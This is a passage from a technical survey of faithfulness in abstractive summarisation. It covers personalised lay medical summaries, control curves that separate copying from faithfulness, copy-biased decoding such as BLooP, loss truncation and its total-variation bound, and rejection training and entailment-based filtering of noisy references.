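The profile lowered the score for restatements by about 2.5 points on average and the score for explanations by about 12, but the summaries met more of the readers' needs. With GPT-5.2, they supplied 55% of the requested definitions, examples and background, up from 33%.

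Five retrieved passages may not cover a correct explanation, and research papers seldom define basic terms, so a score of 51% does not mean that half the explanations were false. The drop is harder to dismiss because the same method produced both figures. But personalised explanations may be more specific, which would make support harder to find without making them less true.

Rewriting the profile as a short first-person life story also risked biasing the summaries. GPT-5.2 judged that 6.5% of Qwen3 4B's summaries introduced or reinforced biased views of a protected group when the profile was a story, compared with none when the same facts appeared as a list. The two GPT models had no such cases. This measure is less reliable than the others because GPT-5.2's judgements matched those of the majority of medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

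Chan and colleagues also tested whether personalised summaries help people. Fifty adults without medical training each read three of Cochrane's own summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary based on that conversation. They scored 9.8 out of 12 on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.0 after Cochrane's. Everyone read the two kinds of summary in the same order, and the personalised ones were shorter, so personalisation may not explain the whole gain. The table covers different summaries, so it isn't known whether the texts that helped readers also had more unsupported explanations.

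### May a faithful lay summary add background?

On a strict definition of faithfulness, a summary can't add an explanation that the abstract doesn't support, because even a correct one is an extrinsic hallucination. But patients need some terms explained. Cochrane's summaries routinely include added explanations, and PLABA's guidelines require them. In the RELAY study, readers rated the personalised summaries higher than Cochrane's on all nine qualities they were asked about, with the largest difference in how well the summaries explained unfamiliar concepts.

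Background is risky partly because readers can't judge it. Their ratings in the same study did not correlate with how much they had understood. Even accurate background can mislead. One participant asked the chatbot about a review of health programmes in childcare centres and received a plausible description of what such programmes usually include. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or activity, but the participant gave the opposite answers. Another learned from the chatbot that a cough medicine was recommended for children over two, and then chose the older group in a question about safety concerns in children under two. Chan and colleagues found these cases by examining the five participants whose scores had fallen most, and some of those falls may be due to chance. Both participants got the background from the chatbot rather than the summary, but background in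 a summary could mislead in the same way.

Treating definitions differently from facts about the study resolves much of the disagreement. "High blood potassium" means the same in every abstract, and a reader can look it up. The date of a search, the number of participants and the size of an effect are specific to one review, and a summariser that can't find them in its source has no basis for stating them. General statements about a treatment or programme are harder to classify, because readers may take them for findings. Even an example can have this effect, because readers who see "such as Parkinson's" added after "neurodegenerative diseases" may conclude that the study included people with Parkinson's.

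A lay summary can therefore reasonably define its terms if someone checks the definitions against a medical source, but it should not add anything that readers could mistake for a result. Matching sentences is not selective enough to produce such references, because it removes most of the stand-alone explanations along with the unsupported date. Joseph and colleagues list this loss of explanations as a limitation of their dataset. PLABA's writers kept the explanations by placing each one inside the sentence that needed it.

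## Testing whether more faithful models merely copy more

Several systems in the earlier sections were more faithful than other systems but also copied more. After Joseph and colleagues filtered the medical training pairs, mT5 made fewer factual errors, but its output was also closer to the source. A summariser could be perfectly faithful by only copying sentences. To find out whether a method improves a model's rewriting, researchers have to compare that model with one that copies just as much.

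### How errors rise with new wording

Durmus and colleagues classed summary sentences by how much copying went into them, giving each sentence the first label that fits:

1. Sentence extraction: the sentence is identical to one in the source.
2. Span extraction: it is an unbroken part of one source sentence.
3. Word extraction: it is what remains of one source sentence after some words are deleted.
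4. Perfect fusion: it joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order.

"Engineers closed the Alder Bridge for about six weeks" is a perfect fusion of the two sentences in the bridge article. A sentence with any new wording fits none of the labels.

About 98% of the pointer-generator's sentences on CNN/DailyMail fit one of the four labels, compared with 41% of the reference sentences. On XSum, fewer than 4% of each system's sentences did. The table shows how annotators rated the sentences that were not straight copies. They judged faithfulness only for sentences that made sense.

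| System | Dataset | New three-word sequences | Made sense | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 93% | 70% |
| BertSum | CNN/DailyMail | 39% | 98% | 95% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97% | 66% | 40% |
| TConvS2S | XSum | 99% | 71% | 39% |
| BertSum | XSum | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The two systems tested on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum were less faithful on XSum, where they used more new wording. Their XSum summaries also made sense less often, so they were not giving up faithfulness to gain fluency. But XSum's references are also noisier, so new wording alone may not explain the drop in faithfulness. The model matters too, since BottomUp used about as much new wording as BertSum on CNN/DailyMail but made far more errors. A fair test has to keep the model and dataset the same and vary only how much the model copies.

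### The control curve

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, in *Faithful or Extractive?*, designed such a test:

1. For every training pair, they computed the reference's coverage, the share of its words that come from the source.
2. They sorted the pairs by coverage and cut them into four groups of roughly equal size, from Q1 (least copying) to Q4 (most).
3. They fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any technique for improving faithfulness. These four models are the controls. A fifth model, the baseline, learned from all the pairs.
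4. They generated summaries of 200 articles with each model and asked three crowdworkers whether the article supported each summary. A model's faithfulness score is the share of "faithful" answers.
5. They plotted each control's faithfulness against its coverage and joined the points into a curve.

A new method counts as progress only if it lies above the curve, which means that it is more faithful than a control that copies equally often. An invented example with three controls shows why this matters:

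| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 60 | 70 | – | – |
| Control 2 | 75 | 82 | – | – |
| Control 3 | 90 | 91 | – | – |
| System A | 85 | 87 | 88 | −1 |
| System B | 70 | 83 | 78 | +5 |

System A has the higher faithfulness score, but it lies two-thirds of the way from control 2 to control 3, where the curve is at 82 + ⅔ × 9 = 88, so choosing more extractive references would have scored slightly higher. Only System B rewrites more accurately than the controls.

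### Results on headlines and how-to articles

Ladhak and colleagues considered CNN/DailyMail too extractive for this test and XSum too noisy. They used 3.8 million pairs from Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, and a million from WikiHow, where it sums up a paragraph of instructions in one sentence.

| Control | Gigaword coverage | Gigaword faithfulness | WikiHow coverage | WikiHow faithfulness |
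|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 81.3 |
| Q2 | 60.6 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 85.3 |
| Q3 | 73.6 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 87.6 |
| Q4 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.2 |

(The original table of these results appears to have the two WikiHow columns swapped. The order here agrees with the paper's other tables.)

Ladhak and colleagues then tested two existing methods. The first, loss truncation, ignores the references that a model predicts least well. The second trains the model only on the words that pass a check by DAE, a classifier that compares each grammatical link between words with the source. In the next table, the "against curve" columns compare results with straight lines drawn between neighbouring controls.

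| System | Gigaword coverage | Gigaword faithfulness | Against curve | WikiHow coverage | WikiHow faithfulness | Against curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 | 84.9 | 87.8 | −0.9 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 | 84.2 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 | 78.7 | 87.8 | +1.2 |
| Selector, stricter | 79.9 | 88.0 | +0.1 | 84.7 | 89.2 | +0.5 |

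Both existing methods beat the baseline on both datasets, but only DAE on WikiHow reached the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the methods gain mainly by copying more, but their results support a narrower claim. On Gigaword, loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which corresponds to a faithfulness gain of only about 0.6 points on that part of the curve. Faithfulness actually rose by 3.8 points, mostly because loss truncation narrowed the gap between the baseline and the curve. Loss truncation therefore improved on the baseline by more than copying explains, but it did no better than training on a more extractive quarter of the data.

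Oddly, the Q3 control, which was trained on a quarter of the pairs, copied slightly less than the baseline but was 3.4 points more faithful. Ladhak and colleagues don't explain this. The baseline may have been less faithful because it was also trained on the low-coverage references, which probably include more of the noisy ones.

Most of these differences are small for a test on 200 articles, where chance can easily move a score by two points. The WikiHow baseline is also uncertain, because its faithfulness is 88.3 in another table in the paper, which would put it almost exactly on the curve.

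### Choosing the freest faithful summary

The selector in the table is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. All four controls summarise the article, and a classifier estimates whether each summary is faithful. The selector discards summaries that score below a threshold and outputs whichever of the rest copies least. For the classifier, they took FactCC, an existing model for detecting inconsistent summaries, and trained it further on the crowdworkers' judgements of the controls. They tested it only on articles it had not trained on. Raising the threshold gives the stricter version, which is more faithful but copies more.

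On Gigaword, the standard selector copied much less than the baseline and was about as faithful. One WikiHow paragraph advises people with a bowel disease to drink water, and perhaps electrolyte drinks after severe diarrhoea. The baseline wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and the selector chose the same sentence with "fluids" instead of "water". *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) notes that studies of this kind measure abstraction on a continuous scale rather than in levels that differ in ways users can interpret.

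A better selector could do much better. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the least copied faithful summary from the four control models, faithfulness reached 98.0% on Gigaword at a coverage of only 63.6. This figure is too optimistic because they used the same judgements to choose and score the summaries. Still, it suggests that for nearly every article at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary. A drawback of the selector is that it needs four models and several hundred human judgements for each dataset.

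### What the references control

The four controls have the same architecture and pre-training, and they are trained on similar numbers of pairs. Changing only the choice of references raised coverage on Gigaword from 50 to 87 and faithfulness from 72 to 89. The copying also carries over to new material. When Katwe and colleagues gave 50 XSum articles to a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail, 97% of the words in its summaries came from the articles, the same share as on CNN/DailyMail.

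But the curve doesn't show that copying alone caused the rise in faithfulness. Unsupported names and dates count as new words, so the Q1 references are probably noisier too, and the Q1 models may hallucinate partly for that reason. On WikiHow, the average source also grows from 51 words in Q1 to 92 in Q4, while the average summary shrinks from 7.6 words to 5.5, and shorter summaries leave less room for mistakes.

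Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated the two effects by changing how much a trained model copies while it writes. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for each copied fragment:

penalty = 2^(−L²/h²)

L is the fragment's length in words, and h sets the penalty's strength. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16, but two separate four-word fragments divide it by only four. Turning the penalty into a reward makes the model copy more. Dreyer and colleagues can therefore draw a whole curve for one model without retraining it. They collected 600 human judgements at each of 17 settings.

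On their scale of abstractiveness, 0 means pure copying and 100 means entirely new wording. At a score of 50, the BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail was faithful 84.4% of the time and the one trained on XSum only 56.7%. The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because even a strong reward for copying lowered that model's abstractiveness only to 56. The test also favoured the XSum model because annotators saw the opening sentence that the dataset removes. References therefore affect both how much a model copies and how often it makes errors at a given level of copying.

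A comparison within one dataset suggests that noise is part of the reason. Multi-News pairs groups of news articles with summaries by professional editors. Dreyer and colleagues trained one model on the first 800 words of each group and another on the first 500, using the same references for both. The 500-word inputs omit more of the material that the references mention, which makes the references noisier. At an abstractiveness of 50, faithfulness was 68.9% for the 800-word model and 64.4% for the 500-word model.

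### BLooP: more copying without training

Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs references that vary in how much they copy. If every reference had a coverage near 0.9, the four controls would bunch together and form no curve for comparison. They argue that datasets with more varied references tend to have the worst faithfulness problems. The test is also hard to apply to the many systems that now summarise from a prompt alone, because they are not fine-tuned on references that could be sorted by how much they copy.

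*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) presents a method for such systems. Before each new word, the method looks up which words follow the previous one anywhere in the source and adds a fixed bonus to their scores. It works on tokens, so these may be pieces of words. For Llama 3.1 8B the bonus is 3, which multiplies a word's odds against words without a bonus by e³, or about 20. Suppose a model summarising the bridge article has written "about six" and gives "months" a probability of 0.6, "weeks" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Only "weeks" follows "six" in the article, so its probability rises to about 0.9.

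The bonus favours word pairs from the source, whether or not the pairs fit together. Every pair in "The bridge will use the northern tunnel" occurs in the bridge article, but the sentence is nonsense. One of Iyer and Caragea's own examples has a similar fault. In its source article, the chairman of Sheffield Wednesday says that three men will form a committee. With BLooP, the Gemma 2 model attributed the statement to the departing chief executive, Paul Aldridge. "Aldridge said" and "said the trio" are both in the article, but in different sentences. Without BLooP, the same model wrongly included Aldridge among the three.

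Iyer and Caragea tested three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on news and scientific papers. On CNN/DailyMail, BLooP changed Llama's first choice of word at about 10% of steps. Recall, the share of the references' new words (those absent from the article) that appeared in Llama's summaries, fell from 4.0% to 2.0% with BLooP. Precision, the share of Llama's new words that appeared in the reference, hardly changed, going from 4.8% to 4.9%. Some of the references' new words are unsupported facts, so low recall is not entirely bad.

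Annotators compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without BLooP. They judged the BLooP summary more faithful in nine cases, less faithful in four and equally faithful in 37. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but if the method had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would still occur about 27% of the time. The annotators judged all 50 pairs equally readable. This suggests that BLooP doesn't harm grammar, but a test in which every pair ties can't detect small differences in style.

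### Would BLooP pass the control test?

Iyer and Caragea argue that the gain in faithfulness justifies the loss of new wording, but they don't compare BLooP with another system that copies equally often. Someone could make that comparison by adding Dreyer and colleagues' reward for copying to Llama and adjusting its strength until the two systems had the same coverage. BLooP would probably not be much more faithful than the other system, since it also rewards copying. Its bonus depends only on whether a word pair occurs in the source, so it doesn't directly help the model rephrase accurately.

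An earlier method can be roughly compared with simply copying more. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a BART model trained on XSum. For each candidate word, the model drafted the rest of the summary, and the method favoured words whose drafts scored well on faithfulness. The share of summaries that annotators found free of factual errors rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, while abstractiveness fell by 7%. When Dreyer and colleagues lowered the abstractiveness of an XSum-trained BART by a similar amount, faithfulness rose only from 45.3% to 51.7%. The articles and rating scales differed, but the larger gain, 13 points against 6, suggests that checking the drafts helped beyond the extra copying. The method takes 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding.

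Copying can still help language models in related tasks. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that among six models answering questions from supplied passages, those that copied more hallucinated less. When they told Mistral 7B to build its answers from reordered source sentences, its automatic scores rose for faithfulness but fell for fluency. Letting the model revise its answer repeatedly kept nearly all of the gain in faithfulness and restored fluency.

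Copying may explain less of the faithfulness of stronger models. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between abstractiveness and human ratings of faithfulness in summaries from nine systems. It was −0.24 for small fine-tuned models, −0.14 for open language models and 0.05 (not significant) for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Those three averaged 96% to 97% on faithfulness, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. If abstractiveness and faithfulness really are unrelated in such models, copying more or less would barely change how faithful they are.

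## Ignoring the references a model finds hardest: loss truncation

Loss truncation, one of the methods that Ladhak and colleagues compared with their control curve, filters the references a model learns from without anyone having to read them. During training, it skips the references to which the model gives the lowest probability, because these should contain most of the unsupported facts. This works only if an unsupported fact makes a reference harder to predict, which is largely true of the headlines its inventors tested it on but much less true of some other datasets.

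### Headlines that need more than one sentence

Kang and Hashimoto developed loss truncation on Gigaword, a news collection. Rush and colleagues had turned it into a summarisation dataset in 2015 by pairing each headline with only the first sentence of its article (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020, *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*). The dataset has 3.8 million pairs. A first sentence averages 31 words, about 7% of the full article, and a headline averages eight.

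Most of the noise in Gigaword comes from pairing each headline with only the first sentence of its article, which leaves out 93% of the text. Matsumaru and colleagues had three people judge 1,000 pairs. By majority vote, the first sentence supported 70.3% of the headlines, and the full article supported 92.8%. UniLM, a model fine-tuned on Gigaword, turned a sentence about record home sales into a headline that placed them "in november". The sentence's only reference to timing was a tax credit expiring "this fall", and the article dated from August.

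Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article's first sentence. Under an ordinary model, the log loss averaged 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others. With natural logarithms, that gap means the model typically assigned a headline with new facts about a millionth of the probability it assigned the others. Among the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained new facts.

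### How log loss treats an outlier

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few references to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the average. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe a single training step as the change that would raise the reference's probability p, multiplied by 1/p. This multiplier is large whenever p is low, whether because the reference contains an unguessable date or because it is badly written.

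Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the problem with a single bell curve fitted to two groups of points, a valid group around zero and an invalid one further to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss covers both groups, and its peak falls between them, where there is hardly any data.

They propose judging a model by the total variation distance (TV) instead. For a given source x, it adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and those of the human writers over every possible text y:

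TV = ½ · sum over all y of | p_model(y | x) − p_ref(y | x) |

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. It also measures how easily someone could tell the model's texts from human ones. If half the texts come from each source, the best guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so at a TV of 0.2 they guess correctly 60% of the time. References that make up 5% of the data can add at most 0.05 to TV, however low a probability the model gives them. The bell curve with the lowest TV therefore stays on the valid group.

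The bell curve has only one peak, so it can fit only one of the groups well, but a neural summariser can learn both. In the weekday example, 60 of 100 references add an unsupported day. A model that never adds one has an infinite log loss but a TV of only 0.6. A model that adds days exactly as often as the references has a TV of zero, so minimising TV still favours inventing days, although it limits the penalty for never doing so. For a flexible model, most of the benefit of loss truncation therefore has to come from removing the bad references.

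### The bound

TV is hard to minimise directly, so Kang and Hashimoto looked for a version of log loss that would keep it low. They started from Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ ½KL. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the model's log loss minus the lowest log loss that any model could reach on the same references. When a model gives some references zero probability, KL is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound on TV.

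Their own result applies after removing a share c of the references. If p_t is the distribution of those that remain,

TV² ≤ ½ · KL(p_t ‖ model) + 2c + c²

The proof is short:

1. Removing a share c of the references changes their distribution by a TV of at most c.
2. The TV between the model and all the references is therefore at most d + c, where d is the TV between the model and the remaining references.
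3. Squaring gives d² + 2cd + c². By Pinsker's inequality, d² is at most ½KL(p_t ‖ model), and 2cd is at most 2c because d cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a model reproduces 80% of the references perfectly and gives the other 20% zero probability. KL over all the references is infinite. Removing the 20% (c = 0.2) reduces KL to zero, and the bound on TV² is then 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44, so TV is at most about 0.66. The true TV is 0.2.

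The last step of the proof makes the bound loose. In this example d is zero, so the second step already gives the exact answer of 0.2. Once c exceeds about 0.41, the final bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 on Gigaword, so the published formula provides no guarantee for their main experiment. The bound also doesn't involve the source text. It limits how far a model can depart from what human writers produce, including their unsupported facts, whichever references are removed.

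### The procedure and the human ratings

The training procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the pairs with ordinary log loss. On Gigaword, this took up half of the 200,000 training steps.
2. Keep a record of recent losses and, every 10,000 examples, recalculate the cutoff that a share c of them exceeds.
3. In the remaining steps, set the loss of any reference above the cutoff to zero, so that the model learns nothing from it.

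Loss truncation needs the initial training because an untrained model has a high loss on every reference, so its losses can't identify the noisy ones. The initial training also lets the model learn fluent phrasing from references it will later skip. A skipped reference can return to training because the model recomputes its loss each time.

After ordinary training in the weekday example, the ending without a day has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92, while each ending with a day has a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.12. With c = 0.6, truncation removes all 60 references with a day, and the model stops adding days. With c = 0.2, it removes only 20 of them, and the model still adds a day half the time.

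If all 60 references instead ended with "police said", that ending would have a loss of only 0.51. The faithful references would have the higher loss, so truncation with c = 0.2 would remove 20 of them and raise the share of references with the unsupported phrase from 60% to 75%. Loss truncation therefore reinforces additions that most references share, although it can remove those that vary.

On Gigaword, c = 0.6 is well above the 35% of headlines that need new facts, so truncation must also skip at least 38% of the headlines that don't. Kang and Hashimoto first sampled headlines from the truncated model without further selection. These samples had a quality score, based on human ratings, of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary model, but their diversity score was lower, at 0.88 compared with 0.98. From a sentence about floods in southern Africa, the ordinary model produced "earthquake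 kills ## in southern africa", where ## stands for a number, while the truncated model produced a headline about the floods.

To test factual accuracy, they sampled many headlines from the truncated model and chose at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. Crowdworkers then rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The selected headlines averaged 3.79, against 3.63 for human headlines, 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search and 2.96 for ordinary sampling. Human headlines are easy to beat on this measure because a third of them contain facts that the article's first sentence lacks. It is also unclear how much truncation contributed, since the researchers did not rate the truncated model without the selection step, or an ordinary model with it.

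### Five datasets

Flores and Cohan tested the method on the Cochrane, CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets, and on two sets of simplified sentences. MedEasi has 1,697 medical pairs, and ASSET has 23,590 pairs written by ten annotators. For each dataset they fine-tuned BART for one pass, normally skipping references above the 80th percentile of loss. They also tried three alternatives:

- an entity cutoff, which ranks references by the loss of their names, dates, numbers and medical conditions only
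- deleting every reference sentence that contains an unsupported entity before training
- deleting every pair whose reference contains one

The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one entity that the software did not find in the source.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Entity cutoff | Sentences deleted | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
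| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Loss truncation reduced the rate on every dataset, but by very different amounts. The software's matching produces false positives, as seen earlier in the CNN/DailyMail figures, so the changes in the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

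The largest improvement on Cochrane came with much lower scores on other measures. ROUGE-L fell from 44.7 with ordinary training to 37.6 with loss truncation and 21.8 with the entity cutoff. Some of this drop is harmless, because a model that stops inventing search dates no longer matches the references' date sentences. *PrefixNLI* gives the same explanation for a lower ROUGE-L on XSum, where its method made summaries more faithful than the references. But one missing sentence per passage can't halve the score. A score based on comparing answers to questions about the texts also fell, from 0.546 to 0.446. A vague or very short output contains few entities and therefore few unsupported ones, so part of the improvement may come from outputs containing less information.

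One published example, a summary of a review of amnioinfusion (a procedure that puts fluid into the womb), suggests that fluency also suffered. Ordinary BART produced a readable summary that ended with an invented date, February 2019. The model with the entity cutoff omitted the date, but its summary included the phrases "no amnioticinfusion" and "transabdominal amniotics", and an ungrammatical sentence beginning "We assessed using GRADE". Loss truncation on whole references also removed the date, but that summary included the nonsensical statement that the review had found no trials of one version of the procedure "outside of clinical trials".

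Deleting pairs was even more drastic on Cochrane, leaving 245 of 3,568 training pairs, because the references are long passages and one unmatched entity is enough to remove a pair. Deleting only the sentences with unmatched entities kept 3,479 pairs, but the model still wrote that the evidence was up to date at 31 December 2017. It is unlikely to have learned that phrase from BBC news, so the deletion probably missed some of the date sentences.

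### Why clean and noisy references have similar losses

Flores and Cohan explain the uneven results by comparing losses after one pass of ordinary training. They count a reference as noisy if it contains an unsupported entity.

| Dataset | Noisy references | Clean references | Unsupported entities | Supported entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
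| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

On MedEasi, noisy references had on average 2.5 times the loss of clean ones, and truncation cut the rate of unsupported entities by 87%. On XSum, they had only 1.14 times the loss, and truncation cut the rate by 6%. Losses also vary so much between individual references that the two groups overlap heavily, and no single cutoff separates them.

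One reason is that averaging the loss over a whole reference dilutes the effect of a single unsupported word. Suppose a reference has 23 words, the XSum average, and every word has a loss of 1 except an invented name, which has a loss of 4. The average is 1.13. A faithful reference with slightly unusual wording could easily average 1.2, and truncation would skip that one first. Looking only at the loss on entities avoids this problem, and on Cochrane, MedEasi and ASSET, unsupported entities had several times the loss of supported ones.

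On XSum, unsupported entities had a lower loss than supported ones. Dilution can't explain this, but the choice of base model probably does. Flores and Cohan used a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum, so it had been trained on these references, including their unsupported additions. A name like "Storm Frank" may be absent from an article about flooding in Scotland, but a model trained on other BBC stories about that storm can predict it. Loss truncation relies on high loss to identify unsupported facts, so it misses those the model has already learned to predict. Their XSum result is therefore weak evidence against the method, although other experiments also found it less effective on XSum.

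*MANTRA* (2025) reports a much cleaner separation in a different task, describing computer code in words. When the researchers deliberately corrupted part of the training data, the losses formed two distinct groups after the second pass. Such corruption is probably easier to detect than one extra fact in a fluent, accurate headline.

### What a model learns first

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved ten versions each of two pre-trained models, BART and PEGASUS, during fine-tuning and had each version summarise 800 articles. On all three datasets, the models learned to copy first. On XSum, BART's summaries had as much new wording as the references after only 10% of the training. Further training raised ROUGE-1 from 41.9 to 44.7, but the share of sentences with errors also gradually rose.

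In one XSum example, the article reports a suspect package at a politician's office. The model soon gave "package" a high probability. It learned "Party", an unsupported word from the name of the politician's party, later and with less confidence. This pattern supports the theory behind loss truncation and suggests that truncation has to start before the model has learned the unsupported words.

Goyal and colleagues therefore trained normally for 5,000 steps and then, for another 5,000, ignored individual words with a loss above the median. One reference says that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The article doesn't mention his first name, the league or the year. The method ignored "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018" and trained on the rest. But it also kept some unsupported material. The model split "flanker", Lam's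 position, into "flank" and "er". "Flank" was hard to predict, but "er" was easy to predict after "flank", so the method kept "er".

On XSum, ignoring the words the model found hardest reduced factual errors, as measured by an automatic classifier, but ignoring whole references did not. Goyal and colleagues think this is because the errors are confined to a few words, perhaps three or four in twenty, so an average over the whole reference hides them. On CNN/DailyMail, where models copy more than the reference writers did, they instead ignored the easiest words, which are mostly copied. This brought the model's wording closer to the references' level of abstractiveness.

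Other variants change how the cut works. Ji and colleagues reduce a word's influence gradually, multiplying its log loss by a weight that depends on its probability p:

weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ)p)

With γ = 0.1, a word with a probability of 0.5 keeps 91% of its influence, and a word with a probability of 0.01 keeps 9%. On Gigaword, a BART model trained this way scored 38.8 on ROUGE-1, against 38.6 with loss truncation and 38.2 with ordinary training. These differences are small, and ROUGE-1 measures similarity to noisy headlines, not faithfulness. In a test on story writing, truncation discarded the longest stories because the loss adds up over words, so the model learned to write very short ones.

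Li, Xu and colleagues argue in *Error Norm Truncation* (2023) that the loss on the reference word ignores how the model distributes the rest of its probability. A model may give the reference word 0.02 because it spreads its probability over many words, or because it gives 0.95 to another word. Their method treats the second case as the stronger sign of an error. In translation, it worked better than loss truncation at every share of data removed, but the noise they added consisted of shuffled and untranslated sentences. An unsupported date is more like the first case, because the model spreads its probability over many possible dates, so this method could keep the words that loss truncation would remove.

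### Teaching a model to reject a word

Ignoring a word during training doesn't teach the model what to write instead. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, give the model an extra option, to reject the next word. If r is the probability of rejecting and p(y) the probability of the reference word, the loss for that word is

−(1 − r) · log( p(y) / (1 − r) ) − α · log(1 − r)

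The first part is the ordinary log loss, reduced in proportion to r, and the second is a penalty that stops the model from rejecting everything. The researchers applied this loss only to entities and usually set α to 1.

One XSum article describes plans for a cancer research centre in Manchester, and the reference adds that the government gave £12.8 million, a sum the article doesn't mention. If the model gives 20 possible sums equal probability, its ordinary loss is log 20, or about 3.0. The new loss is lowest at r = 0.67, where it is about 2.1. If the article had stated the sum and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the ordinary loss would be only 0.1, and rejecting would not help. In general, rejecting lowers the model's loss when the expected ordinary loss is greater than α.

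Beam search lowers each candidate's score according to how strongly the model predicted the rejection marker in place of the candidate's words, with a setting λ controlling the size of the penalty. The marker itself never appears in the finished summary. Ordinary BART's six best candidates for the Manchester article all named a sum, from £1.2 million to £5 million, while the new system wrote that details of the research centre "have been revealed". With greedy decoding, the new system made about as many errors as ordinary BART, because it has already written "has been awarded £" by the time it predicts the rejection marker for the sum.

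Cao and colleagues compared this system with both kinds of truncation on 3,000 XSum articles. FactCC and DAE are classifiers that estimate whether a summary is faithful, and c is the share of references or words ignored. All figures except ROUGE-1 are percentages.

| Training | FactCC | DAE | Entities rated false | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8 | 34.6 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
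| References ignored, c = 0.5 | 24.5 | 37.5 | 16.4 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| References ignored, c = 0.7 | 25.5 | 38.8 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 42.7 |
| Words ignored, c = 0.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 42.2 |
| Words ignored, c = 0.7 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 35.5 |
| Rejection, λ = 0 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 45.1 |
| Rejection, λ = 5 | 32.3 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 29.0 | 41.4 |

These results are less favourable to word-level truncation than those of Goyal and colleagues, who reported better factuality at similar abstractiveness. Cao and colleagues tested the model that Goyal's team had released (the row for c = 0.5) and found fewer new words and slightly more false entities. Rejection training with no decoding penalty (λ = 0) improved all three accuracy measures without lowering ROUGE-1 or increasing copying.

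Human judges confirmed only part of this. On 150 articles, they found the rejection system's summary more faithful than ordinary BART's in 39% of cases and less faithful in 23%. Compared with word-level truncation, it was more faithful in 32% of cases and less faithful in 26%. A gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time if the two systems were equally faithful.

The model also makes mistakes in what it rejects. Among entities that annotators had labelled, it rejected 78% of the false additions, but also 13% of the entities that the article supported and 25% of the true additions. Doubling α more than halved the wrongful rejections, but the model then rejected only 69% of the false additions. Rejection does little to prevent intrinsic errors. In summarising a story about a woman accused of murder, ordinary BART added a "two-year-old daughter" as the victim. The rejection system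 left the victim out, but said in its summary that the woman was in custody after a judge had granted her bail.

### Filtering with a separate checker

A classifier can also look for noisy references before training, using the source text rather than the summariser's loss. This avoids the "police said" problem, because how common a phrase is doesn't affect whether the source supports it. Matsumaru and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on their labelled headlines. It was 91.7% accurate on 179 test pairs, and they used it to remove 29% of the Gigaword training pairs. A model trained on the rest had similar ROUGE scores, and its headlines were considerably more truthful according to human judges and automatic measures.

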